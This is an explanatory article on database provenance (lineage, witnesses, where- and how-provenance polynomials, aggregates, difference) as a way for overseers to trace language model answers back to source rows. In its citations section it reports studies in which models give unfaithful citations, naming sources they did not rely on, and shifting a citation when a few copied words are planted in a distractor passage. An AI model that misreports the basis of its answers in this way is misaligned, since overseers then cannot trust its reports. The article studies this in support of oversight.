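# Formal data provenance as a check on language model answers

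## How a language model answers from a database, and what a link to the data could mean

Data provenance is a record of which source data an output came from, and how. Database research defines it exactly, as the link from a query's result back to the stored rows it came from. Many people now query databases through large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing. They type a question in plain language and get back a sentence, usually without the rows it is based on. The question is whether the exact links of database theory can be extended to that sentence. If so, an overseer, meaning the person or automated checker who must decide whether to rely on the answer, could trace it back to the data.

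### Tables and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a tutorial page for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A cell is the single value where a row meets a column. The two tables below hold the records of an imaginary safety inspectorate. The labels i1 to i5 and s1 to s3 only name the rows.

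**Inspections**

| Row | Site | Year | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i1 | Alder | 2025 | 4 |
| i2 | Alder | 2026 | 1 |
| i3 | Birch | 2025 | 0 |
| i4 | Birch | 2026 | 6 |
| i5 | Cedar | 2026 | 2 |

**Sites**

| Row | Site | Region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | Alder | North |
| s2 | Birch | North |
| s3 | Cedar | South |

A query is a precise instruction for computing a new table from stored ones, and SQL is the standard language for writing queries. Suppose a manager wants to know how many violations inspectors found in the North in 2026. The Inspections table has no column for region, so the query has to join the two tables, which means pairing each inspection with the row of Sites that has the same site name. It then keeps the pairs with region North and year 2026 and adds up their violations:

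```sql
SELECT SUM(violations)
FROM Inspections JOIN Sites ON Inspections.site = Sites.site
WHERE region = 'North' AND year = 2026;
```

The total is an aggregate, one value that the database computes from multiple rows. PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* gives count, sum, average, maximum and minimum as examples. Two inspections qualify here, i2 with 1 violation and i4 with 6, so the result is a table with a single cell containing 7.

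### Three routes to an answer

The manager probably doesn't write SQL, so in text-to-SQL the model writes the query from the question and a description of the tables. The database, which is ordinary software where each query has a fixed meaning, runs the query and does the arithmetic. The model then puts the resulting 7 into words, perhaps as "Inspectors found seven violations in the North in 2026."

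A system can also skip the query. Software copies the rows into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model writes its answer directly from them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) argues that most data processing with language models works this way, whether the input is a table or a long document searched for names and dates. This works well enough with five rows, but nobody can inspect how the model got from the rows to the answer. The model may have added 1 and 6, or it may have arrived at 7 by accident, and the sentence would look the same.

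The third route is a data agent. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a system built on a language model that uses databases, code interpreters and other tools to carry out a data task. The paper grades such systems from 0 to 5, on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At level 1, the system only suggests a query, and a person runs and checks it. At level 2, the agent runs SQL, draws plots and retrieves documents within a pipeline that people designed. At level 3, the agent also designs the pipeline, and people review its plans and outcomes. Given a request for a short report on safety in 2026, an agent might total the violations by region, compare them with 2025, look more closely at Birch and then write three paragraphs.

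Luo and colleagues warn that errors in this setting can pass unnoticed from one stage to the next and grow. A query that misspells "North" returns no rows and no error message. If the agent takes the empty table to mean that the North had no violations, everything it then writes about the regions will be wrong but read just as smoothly.

### From question to sentence

A text-to-SQL system turns the question into a query, runs the query to get a result, and states the result in a sentence. Any of these three steps can fail even if the others succeed, so each needs its own link.

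Suppose the model leaves out the condition on the year when it turns the question into a query. The database runs the query correctly and returns 11, the total of i1, i2, i3 and i4. An overseer who traces the 11 will find those four inspections, and every link will be correct, but the answer will still be wrong. With four rows, the overseer has a fair chance of noticing that two of them date from 2025, but with forty thousand rows the chance of noticing such an error is much lower. The step from question to query needs another kind of link, one that ties each condition in the query to something in the question and shows any condition that is missing.

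Database theory covers only the step from query to result. Because SQL has a defined meaning, we can say exactly which rows the 7 depends on. Rows i2 and i4 supply the numbers, and s1 and s2 show that Alder and Birch lie in the North. Database researchers have several exact definitions of "depends on", and they don't all pick out the same thing. Under any of them, the guarantee covers the computation, not whether the data is correct. If the inspector at Birch wrote 6 but should have written 9, the link leads to the right cell but doesn't reveal the error.

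The guarantee no longer holds once the model writes its sentence. "Seven sites in the North had violations" contains the right number but is false, because the North has only two sites. A link from the word "seven" to the cell that holds 7 would reveal a changed digit, but not this error, which is in the words around the number.

The other two routes differ from this one. When the model reads the rows in its prompt, there is no query or result table between the rows and the answer. Since the computation is unknown, Lin and colleagues look for the link afterwards by running the same model on parts of the input to see which part gives an equivalent answer. A data agent's report, by contrast, may rest on dozens of queries, some of which the agent wrote only after seeing the results of others. To get from a paragraph of the report to a row, an overseer needs the stored trace of all these queries.

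### Provenance, citations and logs

Many systems already add citations, which look like links to the data. A citation is a marker that the model chooses and adds to its sentence, such as a document number or, in the example, the labels i2 and i4. The model generates the marker the same way it generates the words, and nothing in that process ensures that the marker reflects how the answer was produced.

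*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source to produce it. A model can write an answer it learned in training, then find and cite a passage that supports it, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

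A later experiment shows that the connection can be weak. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) had a model answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one passage for each sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved like this for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

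These figures measure how easily a citation can be changed, which is different from how often ordinary citations are wrong. In the Ledger case, the citation was correct before it was disturbed. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters. Still, if four stray words can change a citation, it is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) offers some evidence on the mechanism. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts determined whether a citation appeared. The citation depended heavily on an early match between names, such as "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal state at the answer word mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the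 citation can come from a separate shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. The finding covers one model and short, single-fact questions.

Asking the model where its answer came from is not conclusive either. Lin and colleagues gave models a question, the answer and a text with numbered sentences, and had them list the sentences that the answer came from. They then asked the question again, giving a model only the listed sentences. The lists from gpt-4o-mini led to the original answer in 65% of cases, those from gpt-4o in 74%, and those from gemini-2-flash in about half. Current models are much stronger and may well choose better sentences, but the overseer still has to test their lists before relying on them.

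All of these experiments used passages of text, and there is less evidence about rows in a database. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, finds that evaluations of citation largely leave out data, and knows of no current system built on a language model that cites the subset of a dataset it used, such as the rows that match a condition. A reference to "the inspections database" is of little use to a checker because it does not identify the rows behind the answer.

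An execution log records what ran, for example that a particular query ran at a particular time and returned 7. The software writes the log, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of agent records, that a log of events need not show what depended on what. They sort links by origin. The running software emits some links, and a person or a model infers others afterwards. The weakest are those the agent merely declares, such as a citation that the model writes.

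For SQL, it is fairly easy to get from the log to provenance. The log entry doesn't mention i2 or i4, but anyone with the query and the tables as they stood at the time can work out that the 7 came from them. If a clerk corrects i4 from 6 to 5 next week, the same query returns 6, and the logged 7 looks like a mistake. Silvello makes a related point about citation, which often has to cover a query together with its result, over a source that may since have changed. When the model reads the rows directly, even a perfect log is little help, because it records the five rows the model received and the sentence it produced, but not which rows the sentence came from.

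In writing about language models, "provenance" can also mean the origins of a model's training text. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field. Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples shaped a given output, and Silvello says its methods need a lot of computation and are approximate. Database provenance is a separate and easier problem, because the rows exist outside the model and an overseer can look them up.

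### Who checks, and how much they can read

In the inspectorate example, the manager could read all eight rows. Real overseers can't read all their records. A 2018 California law opened police records on misconduct and serious uses of force, and a coalition of journalists, data scientists and lawyers has been collecting them. Lin and colleagues, who take part in the project, describe a journalist who needs the names of the officers who used force in one incident. The file is 35 pages long, and a model returns one name. The same task then repeats for more than 3,500 cases, across 1.5 million pages.

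The number of cases varies by source. Stanford University's *New database makes once-secret police records accessible to the public* (2025) gives the same number of pages but about 12,000 cases from nearly 500 agencies, with 3,500 as the number of requests to agencies. Reading time depends on the number of pages. At two minutes each, 1.5 million pages would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time. Many people depend on the outcome, since the database has been searched more than 8 million times, according to the project's entry for a journalism award, *Police Records Access Project*.

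Language models did much of the sorting. *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), one of the project's partners, explains that the records arrived disconnected and without useful labels. Models extracted key facts, and the team used them to group documents into cases under continuous manual supervision. Models also filled in fields such as the date and type of incident. The result is in effect a table in which each cell is an answer that someone may need to check.

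Lin and colleagues report that journalists often go through each document by hand. An engineer on the project built a search for keywords such as "Officer" and "Captain". It made the review seven times faster but flagged many irrelevant passages and missed many relevant ones. A dependable link from the name to the few lines that support it would be more useful than either method, because the journalist could read those lines and decide.

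The Police Records Access Project checked the public database in two ways. Staff read a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency and compared their own dates and categories with the model's, and they reviewed every case that the model had classed as misconduct. They also tell users to consult the source files. The full review catches cases that the model wrongly called misconduct, but staff can find misconduct that the model filed under another category only if the case is in the sample. Provenance links on the misconduct labels would also fail to reveal these cases, because a missed case has no misconduct label to trace.

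## Four exact ways to trace a query result to its source rows

Suppose the manager asks which regions had a site with violations in 2026. A model might translate the question into this query:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT region
FROM Inspections JOIN Sites ON Inspections.site = Sites.site
WHERE year = 2026 AND violations > 0;
```

The keyword DISTINCT makes the database merge identical rows, so the result has just two, North and South. An overseer who doubts that North belongs there might ask which source rows contributed to it (its lineage), which of those rows would have been enough to produce it (why-provenance), which cells the word "North" came from (where-provenance), or how the query combined the rows (how-provenance). Each of these terms has an exact definition.

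The definitions work best for positive queries, which use only selection (keeping the rows that meet a condition), projection (keeping some of the columns), join, renaming of columns, and union (combining the rows of two tables). Positive queries exclude aggregates, such as the total of 7, and negation, as in "sites with no inspection". They are convenient because a new row in the database can add rows to the result but never remove one.

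### Lineage

Lineage is the set of all source rows that contributed to an output row. For North it is {i2, i4, s1, s2}, and for South it is {i5, s3}. The idea came from work on data warehouses, which are large databases that combine records from several sources. Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, wanted to trace any item in a warehouse table back to the source items that produced it.

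*Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment* (Cui, Widom and Wiener, 2000) defines exactly which source rows "contributed" to an output row. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates this definition as three conditions on a single operation, such as a join. First, running the operation on the lineage rows alone produces the output row and nothing else. Second, the operation still produces something when any one lineage row is the only row left from its table. Third, no larger set of rows meets the first two conditions.

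For a longer query, tracing works backwards one operation at a time. The last operation in the example merged two copies of "North" into one. One copy came from the pair i2 and s1, and the other from the pair i4 and s2, so all four rows are in the lineage.

A database can find these rows by running a second query, which keeps all the columns and adds the condition that the region is North:

```sql
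SELECT *
FROM Inspections JOIN Sites ON Inspections.site = Sites.site
WHERE year = 2026 AND violations > 0 AND region = 'North';
```

This returns one long row for Alder and one for Birch. Splitting each row into its Inspections and Sites parts gives back i2, s1, i4 and s2.

Lineage doesn't show which rows could be removed without changing the answer. Suppose the manager had instead asked which regions had violations in 2026 at both Alder and Birch. The result would again be North, with the same four rows as its lineage. If i4 turned out to be a mistake, North would still be a correct answer to the original question but not to this one.

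### Why-provenance

A witness is a set of source rows that is enough by itself to produce a given output row. Rows i2 and s1 are a witness for North because the query returns North when it runs on those two rows alone. Any larger set that includes them is also a witness, up to the whole database. The eight rows of the inspectorate's database can form 256 sets, and 112 of those are witnesses for North, though most include irrelevant rows.

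*Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, which keeps only the witnesses that correspond to one way of satisfying the query. Here, each of those is one row from Inspections and one matching row from Sites. For North, that leaves {i2, s1} and {i4, s2} out of the 112 witnesses. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains at least one of the witnesses in the why-provenance, so these two are enough to represent all 112. For the question about both Alder and Birch, the why-provenance is the single witness {i2, s1, i4, s2}, so it shows the difference between the two questions that lineage hides.

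An overseer can use a witness as a small certificate. Anyone can load i2 and s1 into an empty database, run the query and get North. Because the query is positive, no other row in the real database could remove North from the result. An overseer who accepts the query and has checked those two rows would not need to read any others, even if the inspectorate had forty thousand inspections.

Witnesses can also be used to measure how fragile an answer is. North disappears only if every witness loses at least one row, so two rows, such as i2 and i4, would have to be wrong to overturn it. South has only the witness {i5, s3}, so one wrong row is enough. The minimum number of wrong rows can be hard to find in a large database. Cheney and colleagues report that finding the smallest set of source rows whose deletion removes a given output row is NP-hard for queries that combine a join with a projection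 or a union. In practice, the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

### Where-provenance

The where-provenance of an output value is the set of source cells from which the query copied it. For the word "North" in the result, these are the region cells of s1 and s2. North would not be in the result without the inspections i2 and i4, but they are not part of its where-provenance because the query copied nothing from them into the output. In Buneman and Tan's terms, i2 and i4 influenced whether the word appears, but the database extracted it from s1 and s2.

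This kind of link suits an overseer who wants to check a name or figure in the model's sentence against the stored value. But it is weak support for the sentence as a whole. For example, the region cell of s2 confirms that Birch is in the North but is no evidence that inspectors found violations there.

Where-provenance cannot trace values that the query computes, because they have no source cell. For example, the 7 from the manager's earlier question appears in none of the eight rows. Software support is also patchy. ProvSQL, an extension for PostgreSQL, can report the table, row and column behind each output value, but its *Where-Provenance* manual page describes the feature as experimental, and it is off by default.

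### How-provenance

How-provenance is an algebraic expression that shows how the query combined source rows to produce an output row. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen developed it in *Provenance Semirings* (2007) after noticing that researchers working on different problems were doing nearly the same calculation. Some annotated each row with a number to count duplicates. Others annotated rows that might not exist with a true-or-false formula, or used sets of labels to trace lineage. In every case, joining two rows combined their annotations in one way and merging two rows combined them in another. Green and colleagues kept the calculation but replaced the annotations with symbols, one for each source row.

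The example query shows how this works. Each source row starts with its own label as its annotation. Selection multiplies the annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't, so the two inspections from 2025, i1 and i3, drop to 0 and vanish. A join multiplies the annotations of the two rows that it pairs. That leaves this intermediate table:

| Site | Year | Violations | Region | Annotation |
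| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 2026 | 1 | North | i2·s1 |
| Birch | 2026 | 6 | North | i4·s2 |
| Cedar | 2026 | 2 | South | i5·s3 |

Projection then removes every column except the region. The rows for Alder and Birch are now identical, so the database merges them and adds their annotations. North's annotation is i2·s1 + i4·s2, and South's is i5·s3. A union adds annotations in the same way.

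Times therefore stands for joint use of rows, and plus for alternatives. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) give the same reading in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, and add that 0 marks absent data and 1 marks data that is always available. The expression for North means that i2 and s1 together produce it, or i4 and s2 together do. Each product is a derivation, which is one complete way of getting the output row from source rows.

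In this arithmetic, order and grouping don't affect a sum or a product, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Any set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey these rules is a commutative semiring, and it doesn't need subtraction. Examples include the whole numbers from 0 upwards and polynomials such as i2·s1 + i4·s2.

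These rules are needed because database software constantly rearranges queries, for example by applying a filter before a join instead of after it. Green and colleagues prove that a standard set of such rearrangements is valid for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. With any other arithmetic, at least one of these otherwise harmless rearrangements could change the annotations.

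The North polynomial has no exponents and no coefficients other than 1. Both appear if a query joins Sites to itself on region:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.region
FROM Sites AS a JOIN Sites AS b ON a.region = b.region;
```

The database treats a and b as two copies of the same table. For North, it can pair s1 with s1, s1 with s2, s2 with s1, and s2 with s2. Adding the four products gives

s1² + 2·s1·s2 + s2².

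The exponent in s1² means that one derivation used row s1 twice. The coefficient in 2·s1·s2 means that two derivations used the same rows, with the roles of a and b swapped.

This query is not useful as written, because it returns every region in the table. Adding the condition a.site < b.site, which compares the names alphabetically, leaves only the pair of Alder and Birch. The query now finds regions with at least two sites, and North has the polynomial s1·s2. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) uses a query of this form to find cities where at least two people work. In its example table, Paris has three employees, so its polynomial has three products, one for each pair, and Paris stays in the result if any one employee quits. New York has only two employees, so it drops out of the result if either quits.

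Exponents can also show how many times a derivation uses a source row. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a traveller planning a route through South America from a table of border crossings. One trip from Argentina to Brazil has the polynomial a²·b·c, where a is the crossing from Argentina into Brazil, which the traveller makes at the start of the trip and again at the end. Why-provenance reduces the polynomial to a·b·c, which no longer shows that the crossing was repeated.

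That reduction works for any positive query. If we drop the coefficients and exponents, each remaining product lists the rows of one witness, and together these witnesses are the why-provenance. Their union is the lineage. For the self-join, the polynomial s1² + 2·s1·s2 + s2² becomes the witnesses {s1}, {s1, s2} and {s2}, and then the lineage {s1, s2}. These steps are irreversible because different polynomials can reduce to the same witnesses, and different collections of witnesses can have the same lineage. Terminology varies, and Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for what we call lineage here.

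Where-provenance doesn't fit into this order. Every cell it lists belongs to a row in the lineage, but Cheney and colleagues prove that the polynomial doesn't determine which cell. Their counterexample is a table with one row that holds a 1 in both columns, A and B. A query that swaps the columns returns an identical table with an identical polynomial, even though the 1 under A was copied from B and the 1 under B from A. The polynomial can't distinguish the two cells because it has one symbol for the whole row.

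Although how-provenance is the most detailed of the kinds that describe rows, it isn't always the best one to show. If a region had 1,000 sites, the self-join would have a million derivations, while the lineage would be a list of 1,000 rows. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018), in *PUG*, prefer the simpler kind where it is enough, because people can interpret it more easily and software can compute it faster. In their example, a user needs only lineage to find out which web pages an answer about train connections relied on.

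### Answering questions by substitution

The practical value of the polynomial is that an overseer can put values in place of the symbols. If i4 is in dispute, setting it to 0 treats the row as deleted:

i2·s1 + 0·s2 = i2·s1.

The remaining expression isn't 0, so North stays in the query result with that expression as its new provenance. If i2 is then removed as well, the expression becomes 0 and North drops out. The overseer can work this out without rerunning the query or even having access to the tables.

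A polynomial has symbols only for rows that contributed to the result, and it shows the effect of removing those rows but not of changing their contents. Suppose a clerk corrects i4 from 6 violations to 0. For this query, the correction has the same effect as deleting the row, but the overseer has to look at the condition "violations > 0" to know that. If someone adds an inspection that found violations in a new region, the overseer can't tell from the existing polynomials that the result now lacks a row.

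We count derivations by setting every symbol to 1. North has 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 derivations in the manager's query and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 in the self-join. If a row is duplicated, we set its symbol to the number of copies. For example, if the clerk had entered i4 twice, we would set i4 to 2 and get 1·1 + 2·1 = 3, which is how many times the database would return North if the query didn't merge identical rows.

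Green and colleagues prove that, for positive queries, running the query once with symbols and inserting the values later always gives the same result as attaching the values to the source rows first and carrying them through the query. In their example, an output row has the polynomial 2r² + r·s. With five copies of row r and one of row s, it evaluates to 50 + 5 = 55, the number that direct counting gives.

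To check trust, the overseer evaluates the expression with true and false instead of numbers. Plus becomes "or", times becomes "and", and each row is true if the overseer trusts it. If the overseer trusts every row except i4, the expression for North is "(true and true) or (false and true)", which is true, so North has at least one derivation that uses only trusted rows. The overseer can use the lineage to check whether every contributing row is trusted, and that test fails because the lineage includes i4. A system that reports an answer as resting "only on trusted data" should state which of these two tests the answer passed.

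Other substitutions give plus and times less familiar meanings. Amsterdamer and colleagues describe one for secrecy levels, which run from public through confidential and secret to top secret. Times picks the higher of two levels, because using two rows together requires clearance for both. Plus picks the lower, because a reader needs clearance for only one of the alternative derivations. If i2 is secret, i4 is confidential and both site rows are public, then deriving North from i2 and s1 requires secret clearance, but deriving it from i4 and s2 requires only confidential clearance. A reader with confidential clearance may therefore learn that North is in the result.

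Substituting probabilities directly into the polynomial can give a wrong answer. Suppose a language model extracted the inspections from scanned reports, and the overseer gives i2 a 90% chance of being real and i4 a 50% chance, with the site rows certain. Substitution gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which can't be a probability. The correct method is to treat each symbol as an event, read plus as "or" and times as "and", and then calculate the probability of the combined event. If errors in the two rows are independent, North is wrong only when both rows are wrong, so the probability that it is correct is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. Sen and colleagues point out that this last calculation can become very hard for complicated expressions.

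In general, the substitution must be a homomorphism, which means it maps sums to sums, products to products, 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 in the new values' arithmetic. Many natural-sounding scores fail because their arithmetic isn't a semiring. An average trust rating is one example, because averaging two values at a time gives results that depend on the grouping. Averaging 0 with 1, then the result with another 1, gives 0.75, while averaging the two 1s first, then the result with 0, gives 0.5.

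### When the same query is written differently

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. A model that translates the same question into SQL twice may write two different but equivalent queries. Their provenance can differ, although an overseer would like it to stay the same.

Many differences in wording are harmless. The model can list the tables in another order, filter the inspections before joining them, or collect the sites that had violations in 2026 before looking up their regions. North keeps the polynomial i2·s1 + i4·s2 in every case because the semiring rules make these rearrangements valid.

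A redundant join does change the provenance. Suppose the model joins Inspections a second time, under the name "other", and puts no condition on the year of that copy:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Sites.region
FROM Inspections
JOIN Sites ON Inspections.site = Sites.site
JOIN Inspections AS other ON other.site = Sites.site
WHERE Inspections.year = 2026 AND Inspections.violations > 0;
```

The extra join requires that the site have some inspection, and the 2026 inspection already meets that requirement. The query is clumsy but equivalent to the original. In the derivations, however, i2 can now pair with i1 or with itself, and i4 with i3 or with itself. The provenance of North changes as follows:

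| Provenance of North | Original query | With the redundant join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lineage | {i2, i4, s1, s2} | {i1, i2, i3, i4, s1, s2} |
| Why-provenance | {i2, s1}, {i4, s2} | {i2, s1}, {i1, i2, s1}, {i4, s2}, {i3, i4, s2} |
| Where-provenance | region cells of s1 and s2 | region cells of s1 and s2 |
| How-provenance | i2·s1 + i4·s2 | i2²·s1 + i1·i2·s1 + i4²·s2 + i3·i4·s2 |

The lineage now includes two inspections from 2025, one of which found no violations. An overseer who saw i1 and i3 in the list could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the condition on the year. Cheney and colleagues show that lineage can change in this way when a query uses the same table more than once. Cui and colleagues had proved that equivalent versions of a query have the same lineage if they use only selections, projections and joins and each table appears only once.

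Where-provenance stays the same here, but it can change when the query selects a different column. If the manager asks for sites instead of regions, the model can select Inspections.site or Sites.site. The join makes the two equal, so the output is identical, but "Alder" comes from i2 if the query selects Inspections.site and from s1 if it selects Sites.site. This matters if people attach notes to cells. DBNotes, a research system that Cheney and colleagues describe, carries notes to the output according to where-provenance, so a warning on the site cell of s1 would reach the reader only if the query selects Sites.site. DBNotes has an optional mode that removes this difference by collecting the notes from every equivalent version of the query. There are infinitely many versions, but the system needs to examine only a finite number of them.

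For rows, a simpler remedy is to keep only the minimal witnesses. A witness is minimal if removing any row from it stops it from being a witness. In the table above, {i1, i2, s1} isn't minimal, because {i2, s1} is enough, and {i3, i4, s2} isn't minimal either. Without those two, both queries have the same witnesses, {i2, s1} and {i4, s2}. Cheney and colleagues prove that equivalent positive queries always have the same minimal witnesses. Software can find them by computing the why-provenance and discarding every witness that contains a smaller one.

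The overseer can ask whether North survives a deletion, whether it has a fully trusted derivation, and what clearance it requires. These answers depend only on the minimal witnesses, so they are the same however the model wrote the query. But the number of derivations depends on how the query is written. It is 2 for the original query and 4 with the redundant join, so a system shouldn't present it as the number of independent pieces of evidence for an answer.

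Minimal witnesses can also distinguish a clumsy query from a wrong one. Suppose the model leaves out the condition on the year. On the inspectorate's data, the query still returns North and South, so the answer looks right. But the query isn't equivalent to the original. {i1, s1} is now a minimal witness for North, which means an inspection from 2025 is enough to put North in a list that is supposed to be about 2026.

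## Totals, averages and missing rows

People often ask a database for a total, an average or something that is missing. Positive queries cover none of these. Researchers have extended exact provenance to most of them, but the links are often too long to read or leave out what the overseer most needs to know.

### Putting provenance inside the value

When a source row disappears, a positive query can only lose rows from its result, but a total keeps its row and the number in it changes. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that annotations on whole rows can't handle this. For example, the highest number of violations in any 2026 inspection is 6, from i4. Without i4 it would be 2, from i5. An output row containing 2 would need an annotation that is false while i4 is present and true once i4 is removed. No expression built from plus and times can do that, because making a symbol true never makes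 such an expression false.

If the algebra includes "not", the proof no longer applies, but a total would then need a separate output row for each possible value. Twenty source rows can produce more than a million such values.

The solution is to annotate the value itself. Amsterdamer and colleagues write k⊗m for a value m with annotation k, so the violations in the North in 2026 become

(i2·s1)⊗1 + (i4·s2)⊗6.

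The first term means that 1 counts towards the total if i2 and s1 are both present. Once numbers replace the symbols, ⊗ works like ordinary multiplication. Setting every symbol to 1 gives 1 + 6 = 7, setting i4 to 0 gives 1, and setting it to 2, for a duplicated row, gives 13. As with positive queries, the results always match those from rerunning the query on the changed tables. The expression needs only one term for each contribution.

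The expression also contains the numbers, which the polynomials for positive queries don't. If the inspector at Birch should have written 9 instead of 6, the overseer can change the 6 to a 9 and get 10. This works because no condition in the query depends on the number of violations.

A count is a sum in which every row contributes 1, and an average is a sum divided by a count. The average for the North in 2026 is 7/2 = 3.5, and without i4 it is 1/1 = 1. A maximum uses the same terms, with "max" instead of a plus between them.

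For positive queries, the overseer could substitute true for trusted source rows and false for untrusted ones. For sums, the overseer has to use 1 and 0 instead. With true and false, two trusted inspections with 2 violations each would give true⊗2 + true⊗2 = (true or true)⊗2 = true⊗2, which makes a total of 4 indistinguishable from a total of 2. If i4 is the only untrusted row, the total becomes 1, so the choice of which rows to trust changes the answer.

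### Why a few rows are no longer enough

Suppose a national inspectorate carried out a million inspections in 2026 and the manager asks for the total number of violations. The lineage of that total is a million rows, which would take nearly 280 hours to read at one second per row.

A witness was enough for the overseer to check a positive query, because no other row in the database could overturn it, but it isn't enough to check a total. Loading i2, i4, s1 and s2 into an empty database gives 7, but this doesn't show that the real database does, because any further inspection in the North would change the total.

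The maximum is a more deceptive case, because it seems to have a very short proof:

```sql
SELECT MAX(violations) FROM Inspections WHERE year = 2026;
```

The result is 6, and row i4 alone yields it. An interface that linked the 6 to i4 would be correct and look convincing, but i4 is evidence only that some inspection found 6 violations. "The highest number was 6" also means that no inspection found more, which i4 does not support.

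The full expression, i2⊗1 max i4⊗6 max i5⊗2, is a better check because it also includes the rows with fewer violations. With a million inspections, the overseer would instead ask the database to count the inspections in 2026 with more than 6 violations, and expect 0. Both checks cover only the rows that the query reads. If the query also joins Sites to get the region, and a clerk has entered one inspection under "Brich", the join drops that inspection because it has no matching site. The highest number of violations could then be missing from both the answer and its provenance.

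### When the answer depends on an absent row

The manager now asks which sites were not inspected in 2025:

```sql
SELECT site FROM Sites
WHERE site NOT IN (SELECT site FROM Inspections WHERE year = 2025);
```

The result is Cedar. The only source row to link to is s3, which shows that Cedar is a site. The rest of the evidence is that Inspections has no row for Cedar in 2025, so an interface has no row to highlight for that part.

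This query takes the difference of two tables: all sites, minus the sites inspected in 2025. Semirings have no subtraction, so the natural remedy is to add one. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, list five laws that difference obeys in ordinary tables:

- A table minus itself is empty.
- The empty table minus anything is empty.
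- Adding to R whatever S has beyond it gives the same table as adding to S whatever R has beyond it.
- Subtracting two tables together is the same as subtracting them one after the other.
- Joining R with the difference of S and T is the same as joining R with each and then taking the difference.

They prove that for some useful semirings, no definition of subtraction satisfies all five laws and the usual semiring laws. Allowing negative numbers, for instance, breaks the second law, because 0 − 1 is then −1, not 0.

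The most common choice is an operation called monus, written ⊖, which Geerts and Poggi introduced for provenance in 2010. a ⊖ b is the smallest amount that must be added to b to reach at least a. For counts, 5 ⊖ 3 is 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 is 0. For true-or-false formulas, a ⊖ b means "a and not b". Monus always satisfies the first four laws but not always the fifth.

Secrecy levels are one case where the fifth law fails. Suppose a row is secret in S and top secret in both R and T. Subtracting T from S leaves the row secret, because secret is the more open of the two levels, and joining the result with R makes it top secret. If we instead join R with S and with T first, the row is top secret in both results, and subtracting the second from the first leaves nothing. Whether a reader with top-secret clearance sees the row would therefore depend on how a person or model wrote the query.

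The polynomials of how-provenance have the same problem. Amsterdamer and colleagues listed them as satisfying the fifth law, but Sen, Karmakar and colleagues corrected this with a computer-checked proof in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026). Monus on polynomials subtracts the coefficients of matching terms, so x ⊖ y is just x. Multiplying that result by (x + y) gives x² + x·y. Multiplying x and y by (x + y) before applying monus gives (x² + x·y) ⊖ (x·y + y²), which is x².

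The same rule can give the wrong result for Alder. Its provenance in the manager's query is s1 ⊖ i1, since i1 is its inspection in 2025. If we simplify this to s1 and then set the symbols to 1, Alder seems to belong in the result. If we set the symbols first, we get 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, which correctly excludes it. ProvSQL avoids the mistake by storing the ⊖ unevaluated until the user has chosen what to substitute for the symbols.

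If i1 turns out to be a forgery, setting it to 0 in that expression gives 1 ⊖ 0 = 1, so Alder joins the list of sites that inspectors missed. Monus can show the effect of removing a recorded inspection in this way, but it has no symbol for an inspection that nobody recorded, so Cedar's expression is s3 ⊖ 0, which equals s3.

### Explaining what is missing

Why-not provenance explains why a query did not return a given row. Lee and colleagues built their PUG system on the observation that asking why a row is missing from a result is the same as asking why it is present in everything outside the result, so one method can answer both questions. PUG lists every way the query could have produced the row and marks the condition that failed in each.

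One of their examples uses a table of train connections between four cities and asks which pairs have a route with exactly one change but no direct train. New York to Seattle qualifies, and the explanation includes the two routes, one through Washington and one through Chicago, and the missing row for a direct train. Seattle to New York doesn't qualify, and the explanation consists of four failed attempts, one for each city in the table as the place to change.

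For Cedar, a successful derivation would need a row with site Cedar, year 2025 and some number of violations. If we allow only the five numbers that occur in the violations column, five such rows are possible, and the table contains none of them.

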